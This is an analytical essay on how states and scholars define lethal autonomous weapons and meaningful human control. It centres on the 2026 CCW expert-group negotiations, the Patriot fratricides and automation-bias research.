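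In March 2026 the United States delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). It argued that existing humanitarian law does not require fixed standards of control and that such standards could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities. However, "care" describes how conscientiously a person behaves, so a person can exercise it even when the weapon no longer responds to them.

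The June 2026 draft, as 한겨레21 describes it, required "human judgement and control" for LAWS to be used in accordance with humanitarian law, but no longer included the adjective referring to context. By the final session, delegates were debating a separate paragraph listing contextual factors such as the operational setting and the weapon's characteristics. For Norway, "human judgment and control" was already a major concession.

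The chair then suggested reversing the words to "control and human judgment", which makes clear that "human" applies only to judgment, whereas it could plausibly have applied to both nouns before. Israel supported the change, saying that the original wording made it easy to read in a requirement for ongoing human control over the system. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls needed for compliance and that judgment is what must stay human. Japan also supported the change.

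Portugal and Pakistan were the most direct opponents. Pakistan's delegate said that people always take the control measures, since they set the area, duration and target profile. An unqualified "control", the delegate said, could suggest that a machine might control itself. Pakistan also preferred the original order because judgment comes first and control puts it into effect. Several others were reluctant but willing to compromise. Greece accepted the new wording because the following sentence made clear that humans exercise the control. Canada accepted it provided the paragraph kept the human role in deciding how much control was necessary, and Norway provided the surrounding paragraphs preserved the substance.

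The change of order probably mattered less than the dispute over that surrounding text. Ireland proposed that humans must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the system's operation. Singapore thought this implied constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway replied that it meant only that if the law requires a judgment at a particular moment, someone must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. On this reading, a missile-defence system could run unattended for the few seconds of an engagement, but a munition that searches for hours would need a way to receive a changed decision.

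The United States also lobbied outside the negotiating room. Diplomats told Reuters that its position had hardened over six months and that it had formally asked at least six countries for support, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), published on the day of adoption. Like the United States, Russia, India and Türkiye preferred something closer to guidelines than a treaty. On the last day, according to IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document. They removed requirements that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack and that the weapons operate predictably and reliably. 한겨레21 compared the June draft with the published report and found that the limit on the number of autonomous engagements was also gone.

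The adopted report still links compliance with the law to control and human judgment. The United Nations transcript shows that, just before adoption, Türkiye said it understood these words to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control. Many supporters of the stronger wording had also said they were not asking for constant direct control, so Türkiye differed little from them on that point. The dispute was over whether a human must be able to act after launch.

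### What makes control meaningful

Roff and Moyes began with two cases that they expected nearly everyone to reject. One is a machine that applies force without any human control. The other is a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness". Acceptable control lies somewhere above both, and they proposed four elements that increase it:

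- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human action and the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard.

The second element matters more than it seems to. A commander may understand the munition perfectly but know nothing about the village, so the technology is predictable but its effects are not. Roff and Moyes also want a person to start the attack while the information behind it is still relevant. This gives a practical way to judge how long a munition should be allowed to search. If the commander's information about the road is good for twenty minutes, a six-hour search would continue long after that information had expired.

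Their third element is loosely defined. They accept that "another system, process, or human" might provide the intervention, and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. Letting a machine intervene is sensible engineering, since a machine may be the only thing fast enough to stop another machine. But a weapon could then satisfy this part of the element with no person watching it, and the human contribution would have to come from the decision to start the attack and from accountability afterwards.

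In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) drew on existing military practice and on what advocates of the phrase had said to set out three conditions: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful; and the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively.

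Horowitz and Scharre hold that a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control over the weapon. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, knows about the target only through sensors and processors, and relies on computers to guide the missile after launch. On this view, meaningful control requires neither seeing the target directly nor steering the weapon. If it required either, armed forces would have lacked meaningful control for decades. Some critics of modern warfare might accept that conclusion, but no government with armed forces would.

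The two accounts overlap on information and testing but differ on intervention. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions focus on the decision to use the weapon and do not include the power to stop it afterwards. The munition over the village could meet their conditions without an abort command if the commander knew enough about the district at launch. For Roff and Moyes, the lack of an abort command would count against it.

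Horowitz and Scharre also identified a disagreement about the purpose of the principle. On one view, meaningful human control is a way of designing and using weapons so that people can comply with the laws of war. On the other, which they call maximalist, it is an additional requirement, and a weapon that complied with every existing rule would still be illegal without it. They found three problems in the literature that the additional requirement might solve: a gap in accountability when a malfunctioning weapon hits the wrong target, the loss of moral responsibility for killing, and weapons that are lawful when they work but catastrophic when they fail. Human control clearly helps with the last. Because blaming a powerless supervisor would satisfy nobody, human control closes the accountability gap only if the human could have intervened.

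Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the required control should vary with the weapon and its use, and they reject a single standard for all weapons, whether permissive or strict. Attacking targets of opportunity in a populated area requires much more human involvement than intercepting incoming rockets, where milder forms of control might remove the ethical objection just as well. They would consider the mission, the surroundings and how the weapon operates, including how long it loiters and whether it learns. They want strict control as the default, with lighter control for exceptions that states agree on.

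This reading of "context-appropriate" is better than the bare phrase because it specifies where the burden of proof lies. The American term "appropriate" allows similar variation but sets no default. The exceptions are the difficult part. States would have to agree on what counts as a defensive weapon and a sufficiently empty environment, and the environment can change during an attack.

Other accounts add useful measures but do not settle the threshold. In *Taming Killer Robots*, an American Air University paper, Cook calls the meaningful human control standard "useless, and potentially harmful" unless refined, and proposes testing weapons for time, geography and discernment. The ICRC told delegates in September 2026 that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon.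 A commander could control the effects by limiting the munition to ten minutes over an empty valley, or by watching it closely over a town. Close watching is sufficient only if it gives a person control.

### When control is only nominal

The best-known evidence that it may not comes from the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. Ten days later a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified it as a ballistic missile. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for much of his career, analysed the cases for the Army and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). By his count, the two shootdowns made up 18% of the eleven engagements that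 American Patriot units carried out in that phase of the war.

Hawley's explanation was that engineers had automated Patriot's functions without thinking hard enough about the job this left for people, and that the Army then trained crews in fixed drills that did little to prepare them to recognise when the system was wrong. Testers had seen the system misclassify aircraft years earlier. The crew's job had changed from operating a weapon to supervising one, which is harder in some ways because a supervisor has to stay alert through long periods when the machine is right, then notice quickly when it is wrong and have the confidence to overrule it. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the British inquiry into its loss found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

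The two accidents are strong evidence against treating a human's presence as proof of control. The people who shot down the Tornado and killed its crew were trained, had the authority to hold fire, and knew that friendly aircraft were flying nearby. But two accidents cannot show how often supervision fails, and these had other causes, including problems with the equipment aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly.

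Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Holbrook and colleagues tested it in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), using a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which it was. A robot gave a randomly chosen answer, and participants could change their own before deciding whether to strike. When the robot's answer differed from theirs, participants reversed their judgment in most cases across two experiments. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

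The participants were not soldiers, and the task was designed to leave them unsure, which makes it more reasonable to listen to an adviser. The result is still worrying for a rule that relies on human approval, because most participants gave up a view they had already formed. The order of events does seem to matter in other settings. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024), participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong support reduced their accuracy more when they received it before making their own judgment than when they received it afterwards. An officer who sees a truck already labelled "radar" also receives the support before making a judgment.

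Automation bias also varies with how much people know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. This supports Hawley's emphasis on training, but a short introductory course might make the bias worse.

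The same problem affects weapons that are not usually called autonomous. IANS, again relaying the Washington Post, reported that the American military used an AI chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. Many analysts can work at once, so this rate does not show how carefully anyone checked each target. But if approval were a formality, the human's role would be no greater than in supervising an autonomous weapon. The human-centred approach can cover both cases, whereas definitions based on the machine tend to exclude any weapon that a person fires. The deleted provision on reviewing AI-identified targets addressed this use of AI.

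### How well the approach holds up

The greatest practical advantage of this approach is that governments can take part in the discussion without experts in machine learning. Any delegation can discuss whether a commander should know where a weapon will strike. Unlike technical criteria, the approach also does not go out of date when engineers change the software.

The approach also fits humanitarian law, since the law addresses people. Britain's delegate pointed out that the article on precautions in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires judgments about expected effects and anticipated military advantage. Somebody has to make those judgments, and a natural way to assess whether they did so properly is to ask what they knew and could do. Israel, however, maintains that judgment and control are possible means of supporting compliance and not rules in themselves, so a state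 that achieves the lawful outcome by other means has complied. This is a reasonable account of rules about results, but it is less convincing for proportionality, where it is unclear what could replace the attacker's judgment.

The standard complaint about "meaningful human control" is that it is vague. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition it could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that only appears to resolve problems. The usual reply is to break the phrase into measures, as the GGE did with its limits on targets, area and duration. This helps, but as the ICRC acknowledged, the list sets no maximum area or time. Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC said that all of them were required, even if the details varied, while Israel wanted the list to read "can include, where appropriate". Norway praised the chair's wording because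 it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That was a diplomatic success, but it gives an artillery officer poor guidance.

Verification is harder still. An inspector can check whether a munition has a radio link, but not whether its operator will be paying attention when it is used. A battery can also switch from manual to automatic mode without any visible change. The best reply is that people can investigate control after an attack if the system keeps good records of what the operator saw, how long the decision took and how often that operator ever rejected a recommendation. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered the GGE a similar definition of "traceability", covering the recording, preservation and reconstruction of a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. 한겨레21 found that the word does not appear in the final report. A state could still keep such records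 voluntarily, though it would have little reason to show them to anyone else. Supporters can rightly add that nobody verifies proportionality in advance either, and that rule remains useful. But relying on investigation after an attack makes the approach better suited to assigning blame than to controlling which weapons states acquire.

The approach is weakest on the timing of the decision. If deciding on the target profile and search area counts as control, a commander can exercise it hours before the strike and have no further involvement. Israel described judgment exercised through system design, operational parameters and mission planning, without continuous supervision. Canada said that people could take the necessary actions before or during an attack. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning allows an engineer's decision made years earlier to replace the commander's.

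Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that control should be exercised "at the time of attack, not long before". Proportionality depends on the civilians and the military advantage present at a specific attack, and both can change quickly. Norway took a more moderate position, saying that a determination before activation can sometimes be enough, but that the duty of constant care requires people to reassess as circumstances change. Pakistan objected to draft wording that could let a commander satisfy the requirement by determining in good faith that the weapon would comply, regardless of the commander's ability to restrain it afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

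Defenders of early decisions have a point, because every attack involves some delay. A cruise missile may fly for an hour towards coordinates that someone chose before launch, and nobody proposes to ban it for that reason. The munition over the village differs in how much remains undecided during the delay. A long search over a busy district leaves the weapon much more to decide than a short search over a closely observed area. Any rule about how early a human may decide must therefore account for which decisions the weapon will make afterwards.

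## Defining the weapon by the tasks it performs alone

In the task-based approach, whoever writes the definition lists the tasks that make up an attack, marks some as critical, and calls a weapon autonomous if it performs those tasks without a human. It does not matter how the machine performs them, how sophisticated its software is, or whether it also navigates and refuels by itself.

In the strike on the radar truck near the village, the tasks range from searching the district and identifying the truck to using force and checking the damage. Everyone who takes this approach considers the use of force critical. They disagree about how many of the earlier tasks are also critical, and about whether a machine has taken over a task if it shares that task with a person.

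### The ICRC, American and Swiss versions

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in its "critical functions", which it names as selecting and attacking targets. In the wording that UNIDIR analysed in 2017, selecting means to "search for or detect, identify, track, select" a target, and attacking means to "use force against, neutralize, damage or destroy" it. Autonomy in other tasks does not make a weapon autonomous under this definition. The F-35 fighter, for example, already had a limited ability to assess the damage from its own strikes, but damage assessment is not a critical function.

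The ICRC sets no threshold of autonomy. UNIDIR noted that the ICRC had neither defined autonomy nor separated automatic weapons from autonomous ones, and suggested that it might drop the word "autonomous". If states could agree on the critical functions, they would no longer need to grade levels of autonomy. This is a considerable advantage over the technology-centred approach, because nobody has to decide whether a frozen neural network is automatic or autonomous. The task-based approach's weak point is the word "select", which is explained in terms of itself and can mean either choosing a kind of target or finding a particular one.

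The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, has a very similar definition. The current version, quoted in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 wording was "a human operator", but the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change makes no practical difference.

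The directive adds a separate category of semi-autonomous weapons. Such a weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous therefore depends on who selects its target. A missile that steers itself, finds its target again after launch and needs no further guidance is still semi-autonomous if a pilot selected the aircraft it is chasing.

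The two American categories overlap, because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what its makers or users intend. A missile that could select its own targets, though nobody intends it to, would satisfy both definitions, and an official classifying it would have to decide whether ability or intention matters more. Delegates in Geneva argued over much the same question in 2026.

Switzerland's 2017 definition is far broader. It covers any weapon that can perform tasks governed by humanitarian law "in partial or full replacement of a human" when force is used, particularly in the targeting cycle, the sequence of steps from finding a target to checking the result. A weapon that takes over only part of a task is therefore included, and the tasks extend to legal judgements such as proportionality. Switzerland pointed out that the legal review of a weapon that assessed proportionality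 by itself would have to cover that function too. UNIDIR extended this reasoning to software that estimates civilian harm for an officer, who then decides whether to fire. Such software also performs a task governed by humanitarian law, so reviewers would have to examine it as part of the weapon system.

UNIDIR liked that this definition made governments break the targeting cycle into tasks and state whether a person or a machine performs each one. But it thought that almost every modern weapon might qualify. Even an unguided bomb could count as part of an autonomous weapon system if a computer had helped planners choose it. This is hard to reconcile with several governments' claim at the time that no autonomous weapons exist. The result was less of a problem for Switzerland than for most states, because it had said that its definition did not prejudge how states should regulate the weapons.

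Suppose an officer finds the radar truck on a drone's video feed, software estimates the likely civilian deaths, and the officer approves the strike and fires a guided shell at the truck's coordinates. Of the three definitions, only the Swiss one covers this case, because the software has partly replaced a human in judging proportionality.

Suppose the truck drives off, and the officer instead fires a missile that searches the road, recognises that truck, tracks it and hits it. The Swiss definition covers the missile too. Under the American directive it is semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the target. The ICRC's wording is harder to apply. The missile performs four tasks on the ICRC's list without human intervention (searching, identifying, tracking and attacking), but it does not choose between targets.

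If the officer cannot find the truck and sends the circling munition to attack any radar of that type in the district, all three definitions apply.

The ICRC probably would not insist on counting the missile. According to an automatic transcript of the morning debate on 31 August 2026 (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), its delegate told the GGE that the CCW text could exclude weapons whose users determine the specific targets. The delegate objected only to wording that might also exempt a weapon sent against a category of targets, such as tanks. In practice, then, the ICRC and the United States exclude much the same weapons.

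### The opening sentence of paragraph 25

The characterization that the CCW parties adopted in September 2026 also defines the weapon by its tasks. Paragraph 25 of the final report, which UNODA lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, describes a LAWS as one or more weapons combined with technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with no "intervention by a human being operating the system" and "in a way that results in loss of life". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari's post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, quotes the full sentence.

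The chair had been revising this sentence for about two years. His November 2024 draft for the CCW GGE on LAWS used the phrase "integrated combination" of weapons and components. In December 2025, Acheson reports, he added "functionally", replaced "user" with "operator" and restored "identify", which had been dropped in the meantime. The table compares the November 2024 draft with the draft report of July 2026, which repeated the chair's text of 5 June, and with the adopted sentence.

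| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts belong together | "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated technological components" | components "operating together" |
| Verb | "can" | "can" | "is capable of" |
| Tasks | identify, select and engage a target | identify, select and engage a target | identifying, selecting and engaging a target |
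| Result of the engagement | not mentioned | not mentioned | "loss of life" |
| Whose intervention is absent | "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "a human operating the system" | "a human being operating the system" |

The tasks are the same in all three versions. They are close to the ICRC's critical functions, except that identification is a separate function, whereas the ICRC treats it as part of selecting. Several delegations used the ICRC's vocabulary to explain the text. Sweden said that the text focused on autonomy in "critical combat functions", and Italy said that a LAWS must have autonomy in all three functions. France concluded that a weapon with autonomy in only one part of the process falls outside the definition.

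South Africa wanted to insert "positively" before "identify" so that the sentence would include some assurance of reliability. The change could have had the opposite effect, because a weapon that often mistook farm trucks for radars might not have counted as a LAWS, and the rules for LAWS would then not have applied to it. The adopted sentence does not contain the word. Task-based definitions work only if they describe the task without requiring the machine to perform it well.

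Another change could create a loophole, although probably a small one. The December 2025 draft referred to human intervention "in the execution of these tasks", but the chair had removed those words by June. A government might now argue that an operator who only adjusts the munition's altitude has intervened, and that the munition is therefore not a LAWS. That reading would be strained because the phrase about intervention still directly follows the list of tasks. The change to "human being" was a matter of grammar, as the American delegate had complained that "human" is awkward and colloquial as a noun.

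### Which components belong to the weapon

Delegations spent much more time on "functionally integrated". The phrase was meant to cover a weapon whose parts are in different places, such as a sensor on one vehicle and a launcher on another. Mexico considered it crucial for that reason. Russia also wanted to cover such weapons, including those with separate units for target selection and for command and control, and asked the chair to move the phrase so that it described the whole combination.

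The United States said that the term "really doesn't work for us". It proposed referring to components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to identify, select and engage a target. This wording would make clear that the system as a whole performs these tasks and that no single component has to. Australia said that it did not understand the text as meant to cover decision-support systems, which only supply information, but was open to clearer wording.

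That afternoon the chair replaced the disputed words with "that operate together". According to the United Nations transcript, he said the new wording had the same meaning and avoided a term that delegations understood differently and that sounded different in other languages.

In the EJIL: Talk! post, Sari doubts that the new wording means the same as the old. Under the old wording, a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to function. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not be part of the weapon. "Operating together" describes a looser relationship. In a modern network, one sensor may find the truck, an analytical program may confirm that it is a radar, and any of several launchers may fire. These roles can pass to other machines as circumstances change, so nobody could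 say in advance which machines make up the autonomous weapon.

The paragraph was still unsettled on 3 September, the day before adoption, when the chair asked delegations to leave it alone because "we are still doing some thinking on that", according to the United Nations transcript. The following evening he suggested stopping the clock, which in diplomacy means treating a meeting as still on its last day however late it runs. This is probably why AFP (2026) dated the agreement to Saturday, 5 September, while the official date is 4 September.

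### What a weapon can do and what its makers intended

India had proposed changing "can" to "designed to". A definition based on design had a precedent in the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. Ireland objected that India's wording would create another loophole, and Mexico objected that it would exclude a whole range of weapons. Spain's ambassador acknowledged that the chair's version had more support. The group eventually changed "can" to "is capable of".

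Shortly before adoption, the chair read out the understanding on which the group had proceeded. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, and that a system's intended purpose and primary function are irrelevant. The group, he said, had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them. He then invited comments, and the United Nations transcript records no objection. Because this explanation is not in the paragraph itself, a government could still dispute it later, but it would have to explain why it had not objected at the time.

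The choice of verb affects which weapons the definition covers. Suppose the munition over the village normally sends its operator a picture of the truck and waits for approval, but attacks by itself if jamming cuts the link. Its maker can truthfully say that it designed the munition for strikes that a person approves, and that it will nearly always work this way. A definition based on design or primary function would probably exclude the munition, while one based on capability would cover it even if no one ever jams it.

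The same reasoning applies to weapons with several modes. A Patriot battery is still capable of engaging targets automatically when its crew keeps it in manual mode. An armed supply convoy is covered if its gun can find and shoot attackers by itself, even though the convoy's main purpose is to deliver food.

The British government objected in 2024 that a capability test ignores the controls that keep a weapon from acting autonomously. It does, but a crew can change such a control in seconds. A capability test also requires less trust in the state that built the weapon. Anyone with the weapon and enough skill can find out what it does, but only that state has the design documents that show what it was for.

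It is also unclear which weapons count as capable of selecting targets. Many armed drones have a camera, a processor and a weapon, and lack only the software to do so. If a drone counts as capable because an update could add that software, the category becomes very large. If only installed and enabled software counts, a manufacturer can avoid the definition by delivering the drone with the function switched off and sending the activation code later. The chair's explanation does not settle which reading is right. A sensible reading would include functions that are installed but disabled and exclude those not yet written, though states may well disagree about what counts as installed.

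The capability test also does not fit well with paragraph 25(a), which excludes a system when the people carrying out the attack determine its specific target. Whether they do so depends on how they use the weapon rather than on what it can do.

### Why the approach attracted agreement

In 2017 UNIDIR expected a task-based definition to work mainly because it did not depend on any particular kind of technology or stage of development and was simple enough for broad agreement. The first reason has held up very well. The ICRC's 2026 wording, as Sari quotes it, still refers to weapons that select and engage targets "without human intervention", and advances in machine learning have not made a revision necessary. Britain's definition by "higher-level intent" did not last through the same period. Chile stressed that paragraph 25 is not limited to systems with artificial intelligence, so a state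 cannot avoid it by using simpler software.

UNIDIR was also right about agreement, though it took nine years. France, which in 2016 had required a total absence of any link to the chain of command, told the GGE in August 2026 that the characterization should be broad and technologically neutral. Governments agreed on three verbs even though they could not agree on what autonomy is. They were much less united on what the verbs mean, so the subtitle of Sari's post, "Consensus Without Agreement?", is a fair question about the result.

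### Old weapons and distant sensors

Critics usually object that this approach covers weapons that armed forces have used for decades without much controversy. Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down missiles, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty states besides the United States have since adopted it. According to Sari, it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, with no input from an operator during the engagement. It therefore performs every function that anyone has listed as critical. Sari names several similar systems, including the Dutch-made Goalkeeper and the German MANTIS, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds.

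Czechia raised this worry in the final week, warning against interpretations that would automatically include defensive systems working under severe time pressure, such as missile defences and the active protection systems that shield vehicles from incoming projectiles. Sari explains that such weapons have caused less alarm than newer ones because forces have so far used them mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians.

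This shows that a single category can contain weapons with very different risks, but not that the older weapons should be excluded from it. Patriot was an established defensive system when its crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. A definition that exempted it because of its age or purpose would have left out one of the best-documented failures of human control.

The other complaint is that a definition based on selecting targets might cover equipment that is not attached to any weapon, since UNIDIR observed that modern forces use many separate subsystems for this task. But leaving these subsystems out could create a loophole. UNIDIR also pointed out that if each component had to qualify separately, a state could build an autonomous weapon from parts that each fall outside the definition.

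Sari argues in the EJIL: Talk! post that paragraph 25 may be too inclusive. Read literally, it might cover a sensor merely because the sensor can help identify a target. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon or means of warfare, only because it may one day feed data to an autonomous weapon. Sari adds that it is unclear whether anyone intended this.

The fear that a lone sensor could count as a LAWS seems exaggerated, because the sentence describes a combination that can identify, select and engage, and a sensor cannot engage. Legal review is a more serious problem. A lawyer reviewing the network that attacks the radar truck has to know which components could misidentify the truck, such as a surveillance drone that supplies the picture. If any of forty drones might supply that picture, the lawyer has to either review all forty or set conditions on which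 of them may connect to the launcher. Setting conditions seems more practical, and it would give armed forces a reason to decide in advance which sources their weapons may take data from.

In his working paper, Sari separates autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, which produce assessments and recommendations without applying force themselves. This keeps the definition manageable, but it excludes software that recommends a thousand targets to officers who approve them without much thought. Because a human formally performs the last step, such software falls outside every task-based definition except the Swiss one, whose breadth is useful here even though it makes the definition look impractical.

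### Describing a weapon without banning it

Supporters of a broad definition usually answer both complaints by saying that describing a category does not decide what happens to the weapons in it. Pakistan's delegate made this argument most fully on 31 August, saying that paragraph 25 does not by itself prohibit anything, permit anything or impose any obligation, and that the legal consequences come from the prohibitions and regulations elsewhere in the text. France and Chile said much the same. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), a report on the GGE's session a year earlier, contains the same argument, that a broad characterization would not mean a ban on every weapon it covers.

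The reply works well for Phalanx. The December 2025 draft would have prohibited LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. A gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea has neither defect, so its owners could concede that it is a LAWS and keep it. Paragraph 25(c) also leaves states free to modify the characterization later and to exclude particular types of system. Pakistan valued this clause because it allowed the group to adopt an imperfect description and improve it in negotiations. It warned that an overly narrow description would be worse, because that could permanently exclude dangerous systems from the rules.

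A weapon that a ban doesn't cover can still be subject to rules for all LAWS. The December 2025 draft recommended that states test all LAWS in realistic conditions, train their operators, review significant modifications and provide a way to deactivate the weapon in time. A navy that operates Phalanx would probably find most of these measures familiar. It might have more trouble with the recommendation to confine every LAWS to a "defined perimeter". This is easy to do for a battery guarding an airfield, but on a ship the perimeter would have to move with the vessel.

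## What counts as selecting a target

Every task-based definition depends on the word "select", which governments use for several different acts. The munition circling over the village performs most of them. It detects a signal against the background noise, tracks the source as it moves, and identifies it by matching the signal to the target profile. If three matching radars are transmitting, it chooses among them. Finally, it commits to striking one particular truck.

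The ICRC's list of acts under "select" covers nearly the whole targeting sequence, while the Pentagon's directive uses "target selection" only for the last act, deciding to engage a target. The difference matters when people and machines share the work. If a missile searches for and recognises a truck that an officer has already decided to destroy, it has done most of what the ICRC lists under selecting, but it has not selected a target in the Pentagon's sense. The ICRC also separates the acts on its list with commas, so it is unclear whether a weapon has to perform all of them or only some to count as selecting a target.

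### Selection as a series of steps

Sari's working paper, the fullest legal analysis of the question, starts from the ordinary meaning of "select": to pick from alternatives according to some criterion. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates does not select anything, and neither does a mine, which reacts to whoever steps on it.

Armed forces select targets in several steps. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, political leaders first approve the kinds of target that planners may consider. Staff then look for individual objects of those kinds and put them on a list of candidates. Specialists check the intelligence on each one, and reviewers formally decide whether it is a lawful target. The commander ranks the targets that pass and approves some of them for attack. Just before firing, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list, a step called positive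 identification. When a target appears at short notice, staff apply the same criteria faster and less formally.

A machine could in principle take over any of these steps, and armed forces already use software at every stage. But no existing system runs the whole sequence, and Sari expects weapons to perform only its last few steps for the foreseeable future. Judging whether a source is credible, for example, takes far more data and computing power than a munition can carry. The munition over the village therefore does a fairly small part of the selecting. It finds an object that fits the profile, after people have chosen the type of radar, built the profile and decided how close a match has to be.

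### UNIDIR's dilemma

A person loads target signatures into the weapon, and the weapon later matches an object in the field to them. In its 2017 primer, UNIDIR identified a problem with saying which of the two selects the target, because either answer has awkward results.

If the person selects the target, then the technician who programmed the munition selected the truck without knowing that it existed, and the munition only carried out the choice. On this reading, almost no weapon selects its targets, because people nearly always supply the signatures. Only a machine that invented its own categories of target would do so, which is roughly the kind of machine France described in 2016. Britain took a similar position in April 2018 when, Sari reports, it told the GGE that Phalanx can detect a target using parameters set by its controller but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning.

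If a weapon selects a target when it finds a match, the circling munition selects the truck, as most people would expect, but Phalanx also selects the missiles it shoots down. Many homing missiles that armed forces have used for decades also select their targets, since a missile that locks on after launch has to search for its target and recognise it.

Selecting a target can mean choosing a type of target, which people do, or choosing the particular object to attack, which the machine does. The second meaning is clearly better for a definition. Under the first, almost no weapon would count as selecting its own targets. The first also treats a decision to attack radars in general as a decision to attack the particular truck that the weapon hits. The second meaning does, however, need an exception for homing missiles.

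An American paper of 2025, which Sari quotes, suggests how to draw that exception. The operator of a missile that locks on after launch generally expects it to find the particular target that the operator intends to strike, whereas nobody has a particular object in mind for the munition over the village. But the same missile starts to select if the operator widens the search area until the missile may lock on to any vehicle of the right type.

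### Who verifies the target

What counts as selecting a target has legal consequences, because Additional Protocol I requires the people planning or ordering an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object legally counts as a military objective, and confirming that this object is the one about to be hit. The last part, which Sari calls individuation, is the difficult one. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

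For a radar-hunting munition like the one over the village, people make the legal classification before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. The munition then gathers some of the information, checks for a match and confirms the individual target. Sari considers its share in selecting the target modest, because the emission it looks for defines the category. A weapon that recognises vehicles from camera images has a larger share, because it relies on learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. A farmer's truck with a tall mast might have some of those visual features.

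Sari concludes that a commander cannot finish verifying the target when launching such a weapon, because there is no particular truck to verify yet. The same applies to proportionality, since the expected civilian harm and the military advantage depend on which truck the weapon finds and where. Sari sees three ways to comply. The weapon can send its data to a person, who makes the assessment, though this slows the attack. The weapon can make the assessment itself, which hardly anyone thinks current systems can do. Or its designers can make it break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would severely limit its usefulness.

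Sari therefore disagrees with the ICRC, which holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Because an autonomous weapon acts alone after activation, the ICRC wants users to make these determinations beforehand, for every strike that might follow. Sari replies that anyone who takes this view must accept either that no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not believe, or that machines may carry out part of the legal assessment.

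I think the choice is less stark, because the duty is to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Sari agrees that this is a duty of conduct, not of result. A commander who knows that the profile is accurate, the valley is nearly empty and the search will last ten minutes may have done everything feasible to verify whichever radar the weapon finds. The machine's match is then evidence that a person decided in advance to rely on. This defence of the ICRC's position is much weaker for a six-hour search over a village, because the duty to verify continues until the strike while the commander's information gets older.

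### The dispute over "identify"

Much of the argument about selection in the GGE was over whether "identify" should be a separate function. Sari finds five meanings of the word in the group's debates: detecting that an object is there, recognising the particular target someone chose, matching an object to a profile, defining the category before launch, and legally classifying an object as a military objective.

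The chair's draft of November 2024 described weapons that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. Early in 2025, some delegations asked to replace "and/or" with "and" so that the characterization would not cover weapons already in lawful use. Others wanted to keep "and/or" to avoid loopholes. In May the chair removed "identify", explaining that "select" already included it.

At the September 2025 session, many delegations supported the shorter wording. Others objected that identification and selection are distinct phases of targeting, and that merging them could blur the line between LAWS and other weapons. According to a background paper by the chair, the ICRC proposed restoring "identify" and defining it to mean that a system "scans an environment for potential targets" and matches a person or object to a predetermined profile. This reversed the ICRC's 2015 approach, which had treated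 identification as part of selection.

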